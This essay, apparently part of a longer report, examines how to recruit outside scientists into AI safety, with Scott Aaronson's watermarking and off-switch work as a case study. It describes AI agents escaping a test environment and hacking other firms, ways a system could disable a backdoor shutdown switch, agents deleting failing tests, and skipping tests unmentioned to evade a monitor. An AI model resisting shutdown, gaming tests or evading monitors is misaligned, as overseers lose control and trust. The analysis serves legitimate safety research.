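Some years ago, a contributor to an online forum proposed that people worried about AI should talk about "AI accidents" instead of "AI risk". The term would cover everything from a self-driving car crash to a machine that destroys humanity, so sceptics and worried people could agree about the milder accidents and differ only about how severe they could get. Another contributor objected that researchers might agree only because they were thinking of cars. That person predicted a motte-and-bailey, in which someone wants to hold a large claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the modest claim is that accidents are bad, and the large one is a particular theory about superintelligence.

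In 2021, Hendrycks and his co-authors defended each problem on its own merits and did not treat interest in it as support for the theory of catastrophic risk. Others could easily draw that inference, though. If someone cited the thousand or so safety papers of 2026 as proof that machine-learning researchers fear catastrophe, those who study noisy data or interpretability for other reasons could fairly complain that the field had used them.

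Naomi Saphra's remark about people who try to "recruit you to their religion" was about the alignment community in general, not hidden motives. The comparison to religion is common. *Big bang, low bar* quotes critics who said in the Washington Post in 2023 that claims of existential risk "sound closer to a religion than research".

A recruiter who responds to such remarks by hiding a belief in catastrophe gives people more reason for this suspicion than one who states it. Someone who takes free Spanish lessons and later learns that a church runs them to find converts may start to doubt the teachers' friendliness, even if the lessons were good. If the church had put its name on the poster, the student would have little to complain about. This is only an analogy, and the size of the effect among scientists is unknown. But the people a recruiter most wants are established researchers with students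 and colleagues, and one who feels misled can warn a whole department.

### Leading with the danger

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks people who fear AI should say so bluntly and often. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that listeners pick up on a speaker's embarrassment and treat the belief as shameful. They also notice when a proposal doesn't match its stated reason. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised making the threat of extinction much more explicit. He thinks that asking for annual reports in response to such a threat seemed "fishy", and that politicians therefore took the bill for ordinary industrial regulation. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. A friend who helped write it drew the opposite lesson,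 that a slightly weaker version might have become law. Soares concedes that the episode fits both views.

Soares's other evidence comes from seeking endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one claimed to have no time. Soares also reports a high response rate among people he and Yudkowsky had slight personal connections to, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the geneticist George Church. These responses are mildly encouraging for a recruiter who wants scientists from other fields. But most of the people they approached in AI declined to comment, and praising a book is a much smaller commitment than changing one's research.

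Readers of *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* on LessWrong offered another explanation for the warmer reception. One attributed the shift in Washington opinion almost entirely to AI becoming more capable. Another, who had worked on a report written mostly in 2023, remembered strong resistance to printing "extinction" and even "AGI", and said this was no longer a problem. If they are right, frankness may have worked in 2025 because advances in AI had already made the audience more receptive, and it might have failed a few years earlier.

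A former worker at PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of advanced AI, has described trying to recruit people through concerns other than extinction. The worker expected people who joined for any reason to eventually care about the risk of extinction, just as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. PauseAI persuaded the organisers of a Facebook group called "Artists Against Generative AI", which had about 80,000 members, to share its material, but nobody took it up. Campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. After about a year, the worker concluded that extinction should be "front-and-centre" in everything the group did, and that even success on other grounds would have pointed the movement in the wrong direction.

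The worker admits not knowing why the artists showed no interest, and other campaigners still disagree. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that worries about jobs, children and surveillance will bring people to protests. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement built on those worries would drop existential risk altogether.

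This experience is a poor guide to recruiting scientists, because a campaign needs its members to want the same thing. An artist who wants payment for training data may have no objection to superintelligence, and so may stop working with PauseAI as soon as a company offers a licence fee. But if an economist proves that a certain reward makes an AI system report honestly, the proof is valid whether she wanted to help humanity or get promoted. A funder can use her result even if she doesn't share the funder's view of the risk. Leading with the danger makes more sense when recruits will decide which problems matter, because those decisions depend on what they believe.

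### Stating the motive without asking for agreement

Soares's advice is compatible with recruiting sceptics. In a footnote to *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he suggests telling a senator "you don't have to agree with me", stating one's own belief plainly, and offering to work together where interests overlap. A funder could say the same to a physicist. The UK's Alignment Project came fairly close to this approach when it named the danger without asking applicants what they thought of it.

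Mentioning catastrophe gives sceptics an extra sentence or two to read, and it tells undecided readers why the funder thinks the problem matters. The phrasing matters too, because "I think this is dangerous" leaves the reader free to disagree. One LessWrong reader noticed that the statements Soares approved of mostly began with "I", while those he disliked used phrases such as "we can all agree".

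Some scientists will still stop reading at the word "extinction". *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* reports that academics were more likely to find the topic interesting when the conversation was about uncontrollability or interpretability than about existential risk. This is a good reason to start the invitation with the technical problem, but it doesn't justify leaving out the concern about catastrophe that motivates the research.

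A more serious difficulty is that applicants may not believe the promise that belief in catastrophic risk is not required. If they need a grant and read that the funder fears catastrophe, they may guess that a proposal expressing the same fear has a better chance, and write one. Sometimes they would be right. At MATS, for example, applicants who shared the programme's view of the risks did better. A funder who wants sceptics to apply therefore has to keep applicants' beliefs out of both the entry requirements and the selection.

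Reviewers can still ask about relevance if they phrase the question conditionally. A sceptic who doubts that powerful AI systems will deceive their supervisors can still write that, if they did, a certain test would catch some of their false reports. An adviser can help a newcomer make that argument. This would also answer much of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's complaint about gatekeeping, since applicants could explain how a project bears on the worry without sharing it.

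Openness doesn't guarantee trust either. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, told a survey of AI safety experts that outsiders struggle to know how far to trust stated motives when they "lead to the same outcomes as deliberate power-seeking". A funder who warns about AI while gaining influence over it will look suspicious to some people whatever the invitation says.

### Does the reason for silence still hold in 2026?

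Hendrycks was writing in 2021, when talk of AGI could put off academic readers. Since then, several people who once kept such language in the background have begun to use it in public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) lists losing control of AI systems among the serious risks of AI and calls for slower progress in capabilities. John Schulman, who helped write the 2016 and 2021 lists, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of leading AI companies that warns of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

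Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also said the world might have to pace AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he said this after the company disclosed that its own agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. A recruiter in 2021 had no such incident to point to, but scientists who would dismiss a thought experiment can now ask what went wrong with a particular system.

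The employees' statement is weaker evidence of agreement than the number of signatures suggests. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included senior executives. But *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Zvi, 2026) quotes an early count in which 1,095 signatories made up about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI operations. The share was 9.8% at Anthropic and 1.9% at Google. Many employees may share the worry without signing, but the count doesn't show that most of them do. The statement also asks only for tools to control the pace of development and does not mention extinction.

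Even so, a funder who mentions loss of control no longer sounds fringe. Saphra told Transformer that AI safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in academia. Leaving loss of control out of the invitation also hides less than it used to, because an applicant who looks up an AI company that funds a grant will quickly find its leaders talking about the danger.

The publicity has given academics a different reason for suspicion. In the same article, Transformer accuses AI companies of "safety-washing", meaning that their leaders warn that powerful models could be catastrophic and then present their own company as the one to build them safely. A sceptical professor might have taken a funder who talked about catastrophe for a crank in 2021, but may suspect a sales pitch in 2026, especially if an AI company is paying for part of the grant. Naming the funders and explaining what they hope to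 learn might remove that suspicion, but saying less about catastrophe would not.

On balance, the case for keeping the motive in the background was reasonable for a list of problems in 2021, but it is weak for a grant or a job in 2026. A good invitation to a complexity theorist would start with the open question in complexity theory. It would then say who is funding the work, and that the funder thinks an answer could help people keep control of powerful AI systems. It would also say that applicants need not agree, and reviewers would have to avoid holding disagreement against them.

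## What became of one such recruit, Scott Aaronson?

Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked on the theory of quantum computers for about twenty years when he joined OpenAI in 2022 to think about AI safety. He had barely touched AI since graduate school, and he did not accept the usual argument that advanced AI will probably destroy humanity. He has described his reasons for joining and his later changes of mind on his popular blog, and nearly all of the evidence is his own account.

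### An offer of a problem

Aaronson had been reading Eliezer Yudkowsky since about 2006 and already knew the argument for catastrophe. He had never thought superhuman AI impossible, but he couldn't see what anyone could usefully do about it. In 2022 several readers of his blog asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. He told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP in early 2023 that one of them wanted him to stop wasting his life on quantum computing. In *OpenAI!*, the post announcing his move, he recalled answering that money mattered less than finding "an actual potentially-answerable technical question" on which he had an unusual angle. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety group, saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether Aaronson was serious.

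Aaronson does not mention OpenAI requiring him to believe in catastrophic risk. OpenAI's pitch was about interactive proofs, and the company hoped that a person could act as the weak verifier and an AI system as the powerful prover. Aaronson was sceptical and asked why OpenAI wanted a quantum theorist. Part of the answer was Paul Christiano, a former student of Aaronson's at MIT who had helped start OpenAI's safety group and convinced people there that complexity theory mattered to alignment.

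The terms were also easy to accept. Aaronson has young children, and his wife is a professor in Austin, so he would not have moved to San Francisco. OpenAI let him work from Texas and paid his salary so he didn't have to teach, and he kept 30% of his time for his quantum research centre. The NIH study described earlier found that scientists are very reluctant to change subject, and these terms made the change much easier for him.

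Aaronson was recruited within months of being offered a problem to work on, after about fifteen years in which appeals to the danger had failed. But AI had also changed by then, and the same offer might well have failed in 2015. GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 gave researchers something to test their ideas on, which Aaronson says increased his optimism even more than Christiano's theoretical work did. He also admits that he waited until he could point to such systems to justify the subject to critics.

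### Orthodox and Reform

Five months into the job, Aaronson wrote *Reform AI Alignment*, which borrows the names of two branches of Judaism to describe a split among people who worry about AI. The Orthodox, such as Yudkowsky, worry almost entirely about a system that deceives people while it prepares to destroy them, and think it might go from harmless to deadly within hours or days. The Reform camp, where Aaronson placed himself, worries at least as much about people using AI as a weapon. It expects trouble to build up slowly and visibly, entangled with wars, climate change and the state of democracy. The Orthodox have little interest in safety research on existing systems, but the Reform camp considers it one of the only ways to find out which ideas work.

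That last difference comes from a rule Aaronson applies to all of science. A field can make progress if it has experiments or a clear mathematical theory, because either one can show researchers that they are wrong. Quantum computing had the mathematics for decades before it had interesting machines, while deep learning researchers had very little theory but could run experiments on an enormous scale. Alignment, in his view, had neither until about 2020. Without such a check, Aaronson said in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a field may end up working on whatever its influential leaders call important. Amodei had made a similar case for experiments in 2016, but Aaronson's version also includes the work of people who prove theorems.

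Daniel Kokotajlo, who defended the Orthodox side in the comments, thought half of the post's eight contrasts were unfair. He pointed out that even Yudkowsky had often mentioned periods such as six months. On the value of studying existing systems, he accepted Aaronson's description and asked how examining DALL-E's failures could help anyone align an AI agent that might be deceiving them.

In his conversation with Filan, Aaronson replied that deception will probably develop gradually, like other abilities. Someone had asked GPT to write a sorting program that treated the number five differently, in a way that a reader of the code wouldn't notice. GPT's program contained a condition named "not five". Aaronson put this at the level of a preschooler and expected researchers to be able to watch the skill improve. If AI instead went straight from harmless to deadly, he thought there was little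 anyone could have done.

This is a good argument for studying deception while it is still clumsy. It gives much less support to watermarking text, the project that took up most of his first year.

### How the watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson replaced the random pick without changing the probabilities.

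His replacement uses a pseudorandom function, a standard tool in cryptography. It turns any input into a number that looks random to everyone except the holder of a secret key, who can recompute it. For each candidate token, the function takes that token and the four before it and returns a number r between 0 and 1. The software then computes r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gives the token, and picks the token with the highest result.

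Suppose a model has written "The ball rolled down the" and has only two candidates for the next word. The probabilities and r values here are invented.

| Next word | Probability p | Keyed number r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| hill | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| slope | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.41 |

The software picks "hill", although "slope" has the higher keyed number, because the exponent lowers the results of unlikely words more. If the keyed number for "slope" had been 0.90, its result would have been 0.66 and the software would have picked it.

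The penalty is exactly large enough to preserve the model's probabilities. "Hill" wins whenever the number for "slope" is below the cube root of the number for "hill". To anyone without the key, both numbers look uniformly random, so the overall chance of "hill" is the average of r^(1/3) for r between 0 and 1:

∫₀¹ r^(1/3) dr = 3/4

This is the probability that the model gave it. A reader without the key therefore sees text of the same quality as before.

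To test a document, the key holder recomputes r for each token and adds up the values of ln(1/(1 − r)). This requires neither the prompt nor the model's probabilities. A token with r = 0.60 adds 0.92 to the score, and one with r = 0.90 adds 2.30. In text from any other source, r is unrelated to the choice of tokens, and the average score is 1 per token. Watermarked text scores higher because the software favoured tokens with high r. If it always chose between two equally likely tokens, it would take the one with the larger r, and the average would be 1.5. A 400-token essay would then score about 600 instead of 400, and chance would typically move either total by about 20.

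Real text often leaves the model less choice. A list of the first 200 prime numbers, for example, has almost no room for a hidden signal. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed to detect the signal grows with (1/δ²) × log(1/α), where δ is the average entropy per token, a measure of how much choice the model has, and α is the acceptable chance of error. Halving the entropy quadruples the length required, while cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% only doubles it.

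Each number depends on five tokens, so changing one word affects at most five numbers, and rearranging whole sentences affects only the numbers near where sentences meet. But a student can remove the watermark by asking for the essay in French and running it through a translation program, which replaces every token.

### From a prototype to Claude

Aaronson wanted to make it harder to pass off AI text as human, whether in students' essays, mass-produced propaganda, or impersonations meant to incriminate someone. Most of the misuses he could think of depended on hiding the AI's involvement, so a single tool might hinder many of them. He worked out the scheme before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made cheating on essays a worldwide concern. Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a prototype that could give a reasonable signal from a few hundred tokens.

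OpenAI never deployed the watermark. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, its leaders worried mostly that customers would dislike watermarking and switch to a competitor that didn't watermark its text. Each company therefore had a reason to wait for the others to go first. Aaronson hoped California would solve this by requiring watermarks, but the state exempted text.

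Google described SynthID, its own method for watermarking text, in October 2024, as reported in Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025). SynthID runs in Google's Gemini models, and Aaronson calls it extremely similar to his proposal. Google tightly restricts who may use the detector, so it has done little for the professors who keep asking him how to catch cheating. One reason for caution is that people with unrestricted access could keep editing their text until it passes. Anyone with the watermarking key could also forge the watermark and make it appear that a company's model had written something it hadn't.

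In August 2026 Aaronson reported that Anthropic was watermarking Claude's text with a scheme based on SynthID, apparently to comply with European Union rules, and planned to let anyone check for the mark. OpenAI suggested that it would follow. Aaronson had never published a paper on his own scheme, and by the time he began writing one, other researchers had surpassed it. A later result by the theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak and colleagues suggests that no watermark of this kind can be foolproof.

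### Was it the wrong problem?

Some of Aaronson's colleagues in alignment told him that they cared about stopping a superintelligence from wiping out humanity, and not so much about undergraduates' term papers. A harsher criticism would be that he applied techniques he already knew to an easier problem than the one OpenAI had hired him for.

He would probably accept much of the description. He told Filan that the watermark drew on skills he already had, such as proving bounds and finding the right way to formalise a problem, and that he looked for problems "more annoying than existential" because they offered a better chance of progress. He had first tried the problem in OpenAI's pitch, but couldn't turn interactive proofs into more than an analogy. The theorems need an exact statement to verify, such as "White can always win at chess", and "this AI will be good to people" isn't exact. In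 their weekly calls Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, would praise the watermarking and then ask for a mathematical definition of goodness, on which Aaronson had no progress to report.

Aaronson's choice of problem is harder to defend than his use of a familiar technique, since recruiters approach outsiders for the techniques they bring. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk to a UK AISI workshop in October 2025, he answered his colleagues that watermarking raises the deep, general question of whether developers can mark an AI system so that people can always recognise its output. He would like a mark that sits in the ideas of a text and survives translation. Researchers have since made such marks work in practice, though without any guarantee.

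The question is real, but the answer is only partly convincing. Aaronson's scheme is a wrapper around the model, so it works only if whoever runs the model also runs the wrapper. A system that escaped with a copy of its own weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) could run without it. Aaronson told Filan that he didn't know how to build the watermark into the weights. As it stands, the scheme helps against people who misuse a company's model but does almost nothing against a model that has escaped the company's control.

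Another of his projects addresses that danger much more directly. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues showed how to plant a backdoor in certain simple neural networks so that finding it would require solving a problem that computer scientists believe is intractable. They regarded such backdoors as a threat, but Aaronson proposed using one as an off switch, a secret input that would shut an AI system down and that the system couldn't find by examining its own weights.

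He also explained how the off switch could fail. A system could add a rule that blocks any shutdown command it is about to give, or it could train a successor without the backdoor, although it would then have to align the successor with its own goals. Other researchers have since found technical problems in the 2022 paper. The off switch is far from working, but Aaronson had started with an easy problem, as critics expect newcomers to do, and within months he was using the same cryptographic tools on a harder one.

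### His views after 2022

In his March 2023 post *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson gave about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. The first figure was low partly because he doubted the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. He accepted that a brilliant system might care only about making paperclips, but thought it would take some effort to produce one, because learning has tended to improve people's goals as well as their abilities. The comparison with people is weak evidence about machines, and Aaronson acknowledged that Yudkowsky could easily list thirty differences between the two.

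His one-year leave became two years, due to end in the summer of 2024. That May, Leike and Sutskever resigned and OpenAI split up their team. In *Openness on OpenAI*, Aaronson wrote that he had spent fifteen years mostly avoiding the subject and that this "now seems like a huge mistake". A reader asked whether his time at the company had changed his view of how much AI safety mattered. He wasn't sure it had, beyond the very large change that GPT's success had already caused. This gives little support to recruiters who hope that close work on alignment will persuade a sceptic. Aaronson thought that any one of three possible motives would have been reason enough for his work: near-term misuse, long-term existential risk, or scientific curiosity.

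Aaronson stayed in the field after leaving OpenAI. A three-year grant from Coefficient Giving pays for a group in Austin that applies theoretical computer science to alignment, and he now recruits others. His call for postdoctoral fellows asked for a CV, papers, references and research plans, but did not ask about catastrophe. In the 2025 talk, he admitted that after several years he still had no systematic answer to what theorists can contribute, only a collection of problems.

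One of these problems is a conjecture by Christiano about interpretability. Suppose a network never gives a certain bad output, although a random network of its size would almost certainly give it for some input. Christiano conjectures that some short piece of evidence would always let a checker tell such a network from a random one. Aaronson doubts it, because the network might avoid the bad output for reasons that nobody could untangle. He and an undergraduate, John Dunbar, have worked out which networks the question makes sense for. In some designs, a random network gives nearly the same output whatever the input, so there is nothing to explain. They proved that very wide random networks avoid this if the function each artificial neuron applies to its input averages zero over normally distributed inputs. Their result doesn't settle the conjecture, but it concerns neural networks, whereas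 Christiano posed his question about simpler circuits.

Aaronson also wants theorems about distributional shift to help tell whether a model that sounds helpful and harmless in testing will stay that way in use. That question is much closer to the central fear about AI than term papers are.

In 2023 he had told Filan that he would be more frightened if, for example, an AI system deceived people for some purpose of its own and copied itself across the internet. He also wanted a measure on which superhuman performance would be both recognisable and alarming, and suggested famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. In August 2026, after AI systems had broken out of their test environments, Aaronson noted that people had ridiculed the rationalists, the online community around Yudkowsky, for predicting this. He took some comfort that the systems were only trying to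 cheat on their evaluations, and he doubted that this was "literally our last year alive". In September, Aaronson recalled in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that twenty years earlier people like him had named such breakouts as the warning signs that would come before any takeover.

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof that VP and VNP are different, and OpenAI released another later that day. The problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, is in Aaronson's own field and had been open since the 1970s. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, mentions that Anthropic had also just proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis. A complexity theorist's skill at proving things may now matter less to a recruiter than it did in 2022. Aaronson said in 2024 that alignment had plenty of vague requests to formalise something but few precise conjectures ready to prove.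 If AI systems can now settle many precise conjectures, outsiders may be most useful for writing them.

### Other routes into the field

Aaronson's case shows that a scientist can join without accepting the argument for doom, produce something that large companies use, and stay. It doesn't show how often this happens. Few complexity theorists have had a leading alignment researcher as a student, or a blog that OpenAI's safety staff read. A physicist who tried alignment for a year and went back to physics would also be much less likely to leave a record like his.

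Unlike Aaronson, Christiano was already interested in alignment as a student. He finished a doctorate in quantum computing, then left that field to work on alignment full-time. He later helped to put the worry into terms that a complexity theorist would recognise, so recruiting Aaronson, a sceptic, depended partly on someone who had needed no persuading. Barak's views were closer to Aaronson's. In November 2022 he and Ben Edelman published an essay with much the same outlook as the Reform post. In a comment on Aaronson's blog the following March, Barak wrote that he saw no reason to expect very intelligent systems to pursue a single goal obsessively, and doubted that they could hide their intentions perfectly until they struck. He has since worked on the limits of watermarking.

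Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist who became a co-founder of Anthropic, came to AI without being offered a safety problem. In the company's video *Building Anthropic*, he says he had grown bored with physics and wanted to work with friends. Amodei recalls that he never made an explicit pitch, but kept showing Kaplan what AI models could do until Kaplan agreed the methods were very general. Kaplan's best-known early AI work, published in 2020, found that language models improve predictably as they get larger and train on more data. That finding did more for capabilities than for alignment. The results Amodei showed him were a good reason to work on AI but, unlike Leike's offer to Aaronson, no particular reason to begin with safety.

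## Which concrete problems also bear on catastrophe?

Scott Aaronson's proposed off switch bears much more directly on catastrophe than his watermark does. A recruiter would want to know how directly a problem bears on catastrophe before paying someone to spend three years on it.

### Three tests of relevance

One test is whether the same mechanism produces both everyday and catastrophic failures. Suppose a travel assistant gives the wrong departure time because its timetable is a year old. This needs fixing, but an old timetable would never lead a powerful system to resist its supervisors. By contrast, suppose a coding agent deletes the tests its program fails, because training rewarded it for a clean test report. A much more powerful system might falsify a safety report for the same reason.

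Another test is whether the remedy still works on a more capable system. An engineer can guard against a careless coding agent by reading all 200 lines it writes. If the next agent writes 200,000 lines a day, the engineer can't keep up, even if that agent is no more inclined to cheat.

The remedy should also work if the system conceals the failure. For example, a filter that searches an agent's notes for phrases such as "skip the tests" will miss an agent that skips the tests without mentioning it there.

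A funder can choose a problem whose mechanism is highly relevant to catastrophe and still pay for a solution that has no bearing on it, because capability and concealment are tests of the solution, not of the problem.

A remedy that fails when a system conceals its behavior may still have some value. If deception develops gradually, as Aaronson expects, crude methods may for some years catch systems that deceive clumsily. The danger is that people will keep trusting those methods after systems get better at deceiving.

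### Critch's ratings

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (November 2020), the AI researcher Andrew Critch scored ten research areas on how helpful further work would be in preventing AI from posing risks comparable to human extinction or worse. He also scored how much a researcher would learn about such risks from working in each area, and how neglected each area was. He called the scores entirely subjective and said he had made almost no allowance for other researchers' opinions.

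| Area | Subject | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Coping with distributional shift | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Preference learning | Inferring what people want | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training systems that interact | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | The mathematics of agents and decisions | 3 | 8 | 8 |
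| Side-effect minimisation | Avoiding unintended damage | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines work together | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Fairness | Constraining systems to treat people fairly | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms for group decisions | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | Why systems produce their outputs | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Accountability | Holding people responsible for AI's effects | 8 | 3 | 7 |

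All scores are out of ten. Distributional shift and side effects, which recruiters had been offering as research areas since 2016, received two of the lowest.

Critch gave distributional shift one point because companies can't sell unreliable products and will pay for this research anyway. He expected progress to speed up the release of powerful systems, leaving society less time to agree on how to govern them. He also thought researchers in the area rarely thought about the society that would receive their inventions.

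He still thought the subject worth learning about, partly because of a calculation about scale. Suppose people delegate a task to an AI system a million times, and any one of those occasions could end in disaster. For even a 55% chance that all of them will be safe, each must have about a 99.99994% chance of being safe (0.9999994^1,000,000 ≈ 0.55). A thousand successful trials can't establish that level of safety, especially if conditions keep changing.

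Side-effect research got four points because it dealt mostly with accidents an AI system causes while working for its owner. Critch was more worried about harm to outsiders, and most of all about harm from several systems interacting. Suppose two delivery companies' routing agents each steer vans away from the other's traffic, and together they fill a quiet street. Neither agent has malfunctioned, and it is hard to say which company is to blame. Critch thought legal systems handle such cases badly, so companies have little reason to prevent them.

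Interpretability scored eight. It could keep developers from misjudging their own systems and make those developers easier to hold accountable. Critch thought its most important use might be between institutions or countries, which could cooperate more easily if they could see how each other's AI systems reasoned. He said he might lose enthusiasm if the work came to serve mainly commercial or military ends. He also predicted that interpretability would be far less neglected by 2030, and it was already the largest category in the count of safety papers up to 2026.

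These scores reflect an unusual view of where the danger lies. In a later comment, Critch wrote that most, or at least the largest share, of his worry concerned problems other than a single system being misaligned with its users or creators. He therefore rated alignment research as generally unhelpful for preventing extinction. His objection to work on distributional shift was about its effect on release dates, so it could hold even if the work passed all three tests of relevance. That effect is a drawback to weigh against relevance, and it matters most to people who think that catastrophe is close.

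### Objections from Christiano and Shah

In the comments on Critch's post, Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 list, questioned the point about release dates. Critch seemed to assume that companies release a system as soon as its reliability reaches a fixed level, so that research changes the release date but not the product. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed.

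In an invented example, a company's system starts with 30 points each for reliability and speed and gains 5 points in each every year. On Critch's assumption, the company releases the system when reliability reaches 50, which takes four years. If outside researchers add 10 points of reliability at the start, the company releases it after two years, still with a reliability of 50. On Christiano's assumption, the company might release it when the two scores total 100, which also takes four years without the outside research. With the research, the company releases it after three years, when it scores 55 for reliability and 45 for speed.

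Critch confirmed that he more or less assumed this. He thought reliability mattered so much in decisions about real technology that treating it as the only factor was roughly correct. But companies released chatbots that still often invented facts, because they were useful in other ways, so Christiano's assumption seems closer to the truth. Even in Christiano's version of the example, though, the release comes earlier, and someone who badly wants more time may not think 5 points of reliability are worth losing a year.

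Christiano also thought that Critch had missed the point of research on distributional shift. Developers can test a system only before they release it, and he described the goal of the research as basically to find out whether the system will keep behaving well afterwards. He thought many people expect much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour that developers would have recognised as bad if they had seen it in training. If so, the robot that uses factory chemicals in an office and the system that turns on its developers after release both pass the tests and then behave differently.

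Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued from Critch's premises. Critch believed that technical research helps mainly by showing that AI companies could meet a public demand, which makes it harder for them to dismiss the demand as impossible. Shah replied that most such demands ask companies to give their systems a vaguely described property, such as being "fair". Meeting one requires training the system towards the property, which is close to preference learning, and making sure that it keeps the property in new situations, which is robustness. For example, he expected the two together to help ensure within a decade that language systems almost never deceive people into thinking they are human.

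Shah's argument is strong because it starts from Critch's theory and still leads to higher scores for two of the areas Critch rated lowest. It doesn't establish how much higher those scores should be. Christiano suspected that most of the disagreement came from different estimates of how large the various risks were, which no argument about a single research area could resolve.

### Hendrycks's case for robustness

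Adversarial robustness, the study of inputs altered to fool a model, has no separate entry in Critch's table, but it is closely related to the robustness research he placed at the bottom. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) rated it much higher in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, giving it the top mark for importance, though the lowest for neglectedness.

Their argument concerns gamed proxies. Developers can't write down everything people value, so they may train one model to score how good an outcome is and a second system to get high scores. The scoring model is a proxy for human values, and the second system may find its mistakes. Suppose the scorer badly overrates one plan in a million. Someone who uses it to choose among ten plans will almost certainly never see an overrated one. A system that searches ten million plans for the highest score will find about ten, and will probably choose one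 of them because their scores are inflated.

Optimizing a system to get high scores from a trained model resembles an attack on that model. Someone who alters a photograph until a classifier calls a panda a gibbon is also searching for inputs that a trained model gets wrong. If researchers could make models that withstand such searches, the system being scored would find it easier to get a high score by doing what people want than by exploiting an error. This robustness would also help models that watch for dangerous behaviour, since a system trying to avoid detection would look for behaviour they miss.

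The mechanism therefore seems to be the same, and it matters more in more capable systems because they search more thoroughly. It is less clear whether the remedies carry over. In a post written for readers who already worried about catastrophe, Hendrycks and his co-author listed objections to each area. They noted the field's reliance on small changes to images and how little knowledge had passed between work on images and work on text. They also mentioned a more speculative objection, that two intelligent systems might collude, in which case the scorer's robustness to attack wouldn't matter.

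Hendrycks linked other ordinary problems to catastrophe less directly. In the Alignment Newsletter, he defended cybersecurity research partly by arguing that flaws in ordinary software could let people steal and spread powerful models, which he thought might be worse than the spread of nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Mazeika added that cyberattacks could help start a war between great powers. They recommended forecasting tools for political leaders because humanity had come closest to global catastrophe in moments such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, when people had to decide quickly with little foresight.

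In these cases the everyday failure and the catastrophe share a mechanism only loosely. Better security helps with both, because the same stolen password could expose a customer database or a dangerous model. A forecasting tool helps prevent catastrophe only if it improves a leader's decision in a crisis and that decision is the one that averts a war, so the argument for it can fail at either step.

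### A questionnaire about catastrophe

Hendrycks and Mazeika designed a 15-item questionnaire, called an x-risk sheet, so that researchers would work through such arguments for their own papers. Some items ask for a written answer, such as a future scenario in which the research could prevent a sudden, large loss of life. Others are boxes to tick if a possible weakness applies, such as the method depending on human reliability or competition pushing companies to abandon it. A second part asks whether the work improves safety more than capabilities.

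They divide risk into components with a rough equation:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact. A chemical plant can reduce risk by using less dangerous chemicals, moving away from the town, or giving its workers protective clothing. In AI, alignment makes the system less hazardous, monitoring reduces exposure, and robustness reduces vulnerability.

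They recommend that researchers measure how their methods affect capabilities. For example, researchers whose method helps an image model notice unfamiliar pictures should also report whether it raises the model's accuracy on ordinary ones, since a general improvement would have come anyway as AI advanced.

One completed sheet covers a well-known 2018 paper on adversarial training, which makes an image model more robust by showing it altered pictures while it learns. According to the sheet, the paper's measure of a small alteration might be irrelevant to gamed proxies, but the general method could work with a better measure. The box for competitive pressure is ticked because the method made models less accurate on normal images and more expensive to train. The sheet also lists "field-building through creating a metric" among the indirect benefits.

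Hendrycks and Mazeika would probably find the three tests used here too strict. They argue that it is a mistake to demand a direct link between a paper and a particular failure, because accidents in complex systems have many indirect causes, such as a poor safety culture or badly designed alarms. The two fatal car crashes that Raji and Dobbe describe support this argument. But researchers can claim an indirect benefit for almost anything. Nearly every popular benchmark, including those that mainly advance capabilities, creates a metric and builds a field.

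Another weakness of the sheets is that researchers assess their own work. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in five examples, at least two for papers Hendrycks had co-written, and presented all five papers as reducing the risk. A completed sheet for a paper with no bearing on catastrophe would have shown whether the questionnaire can be used to distinguish such papers from relevant ones.

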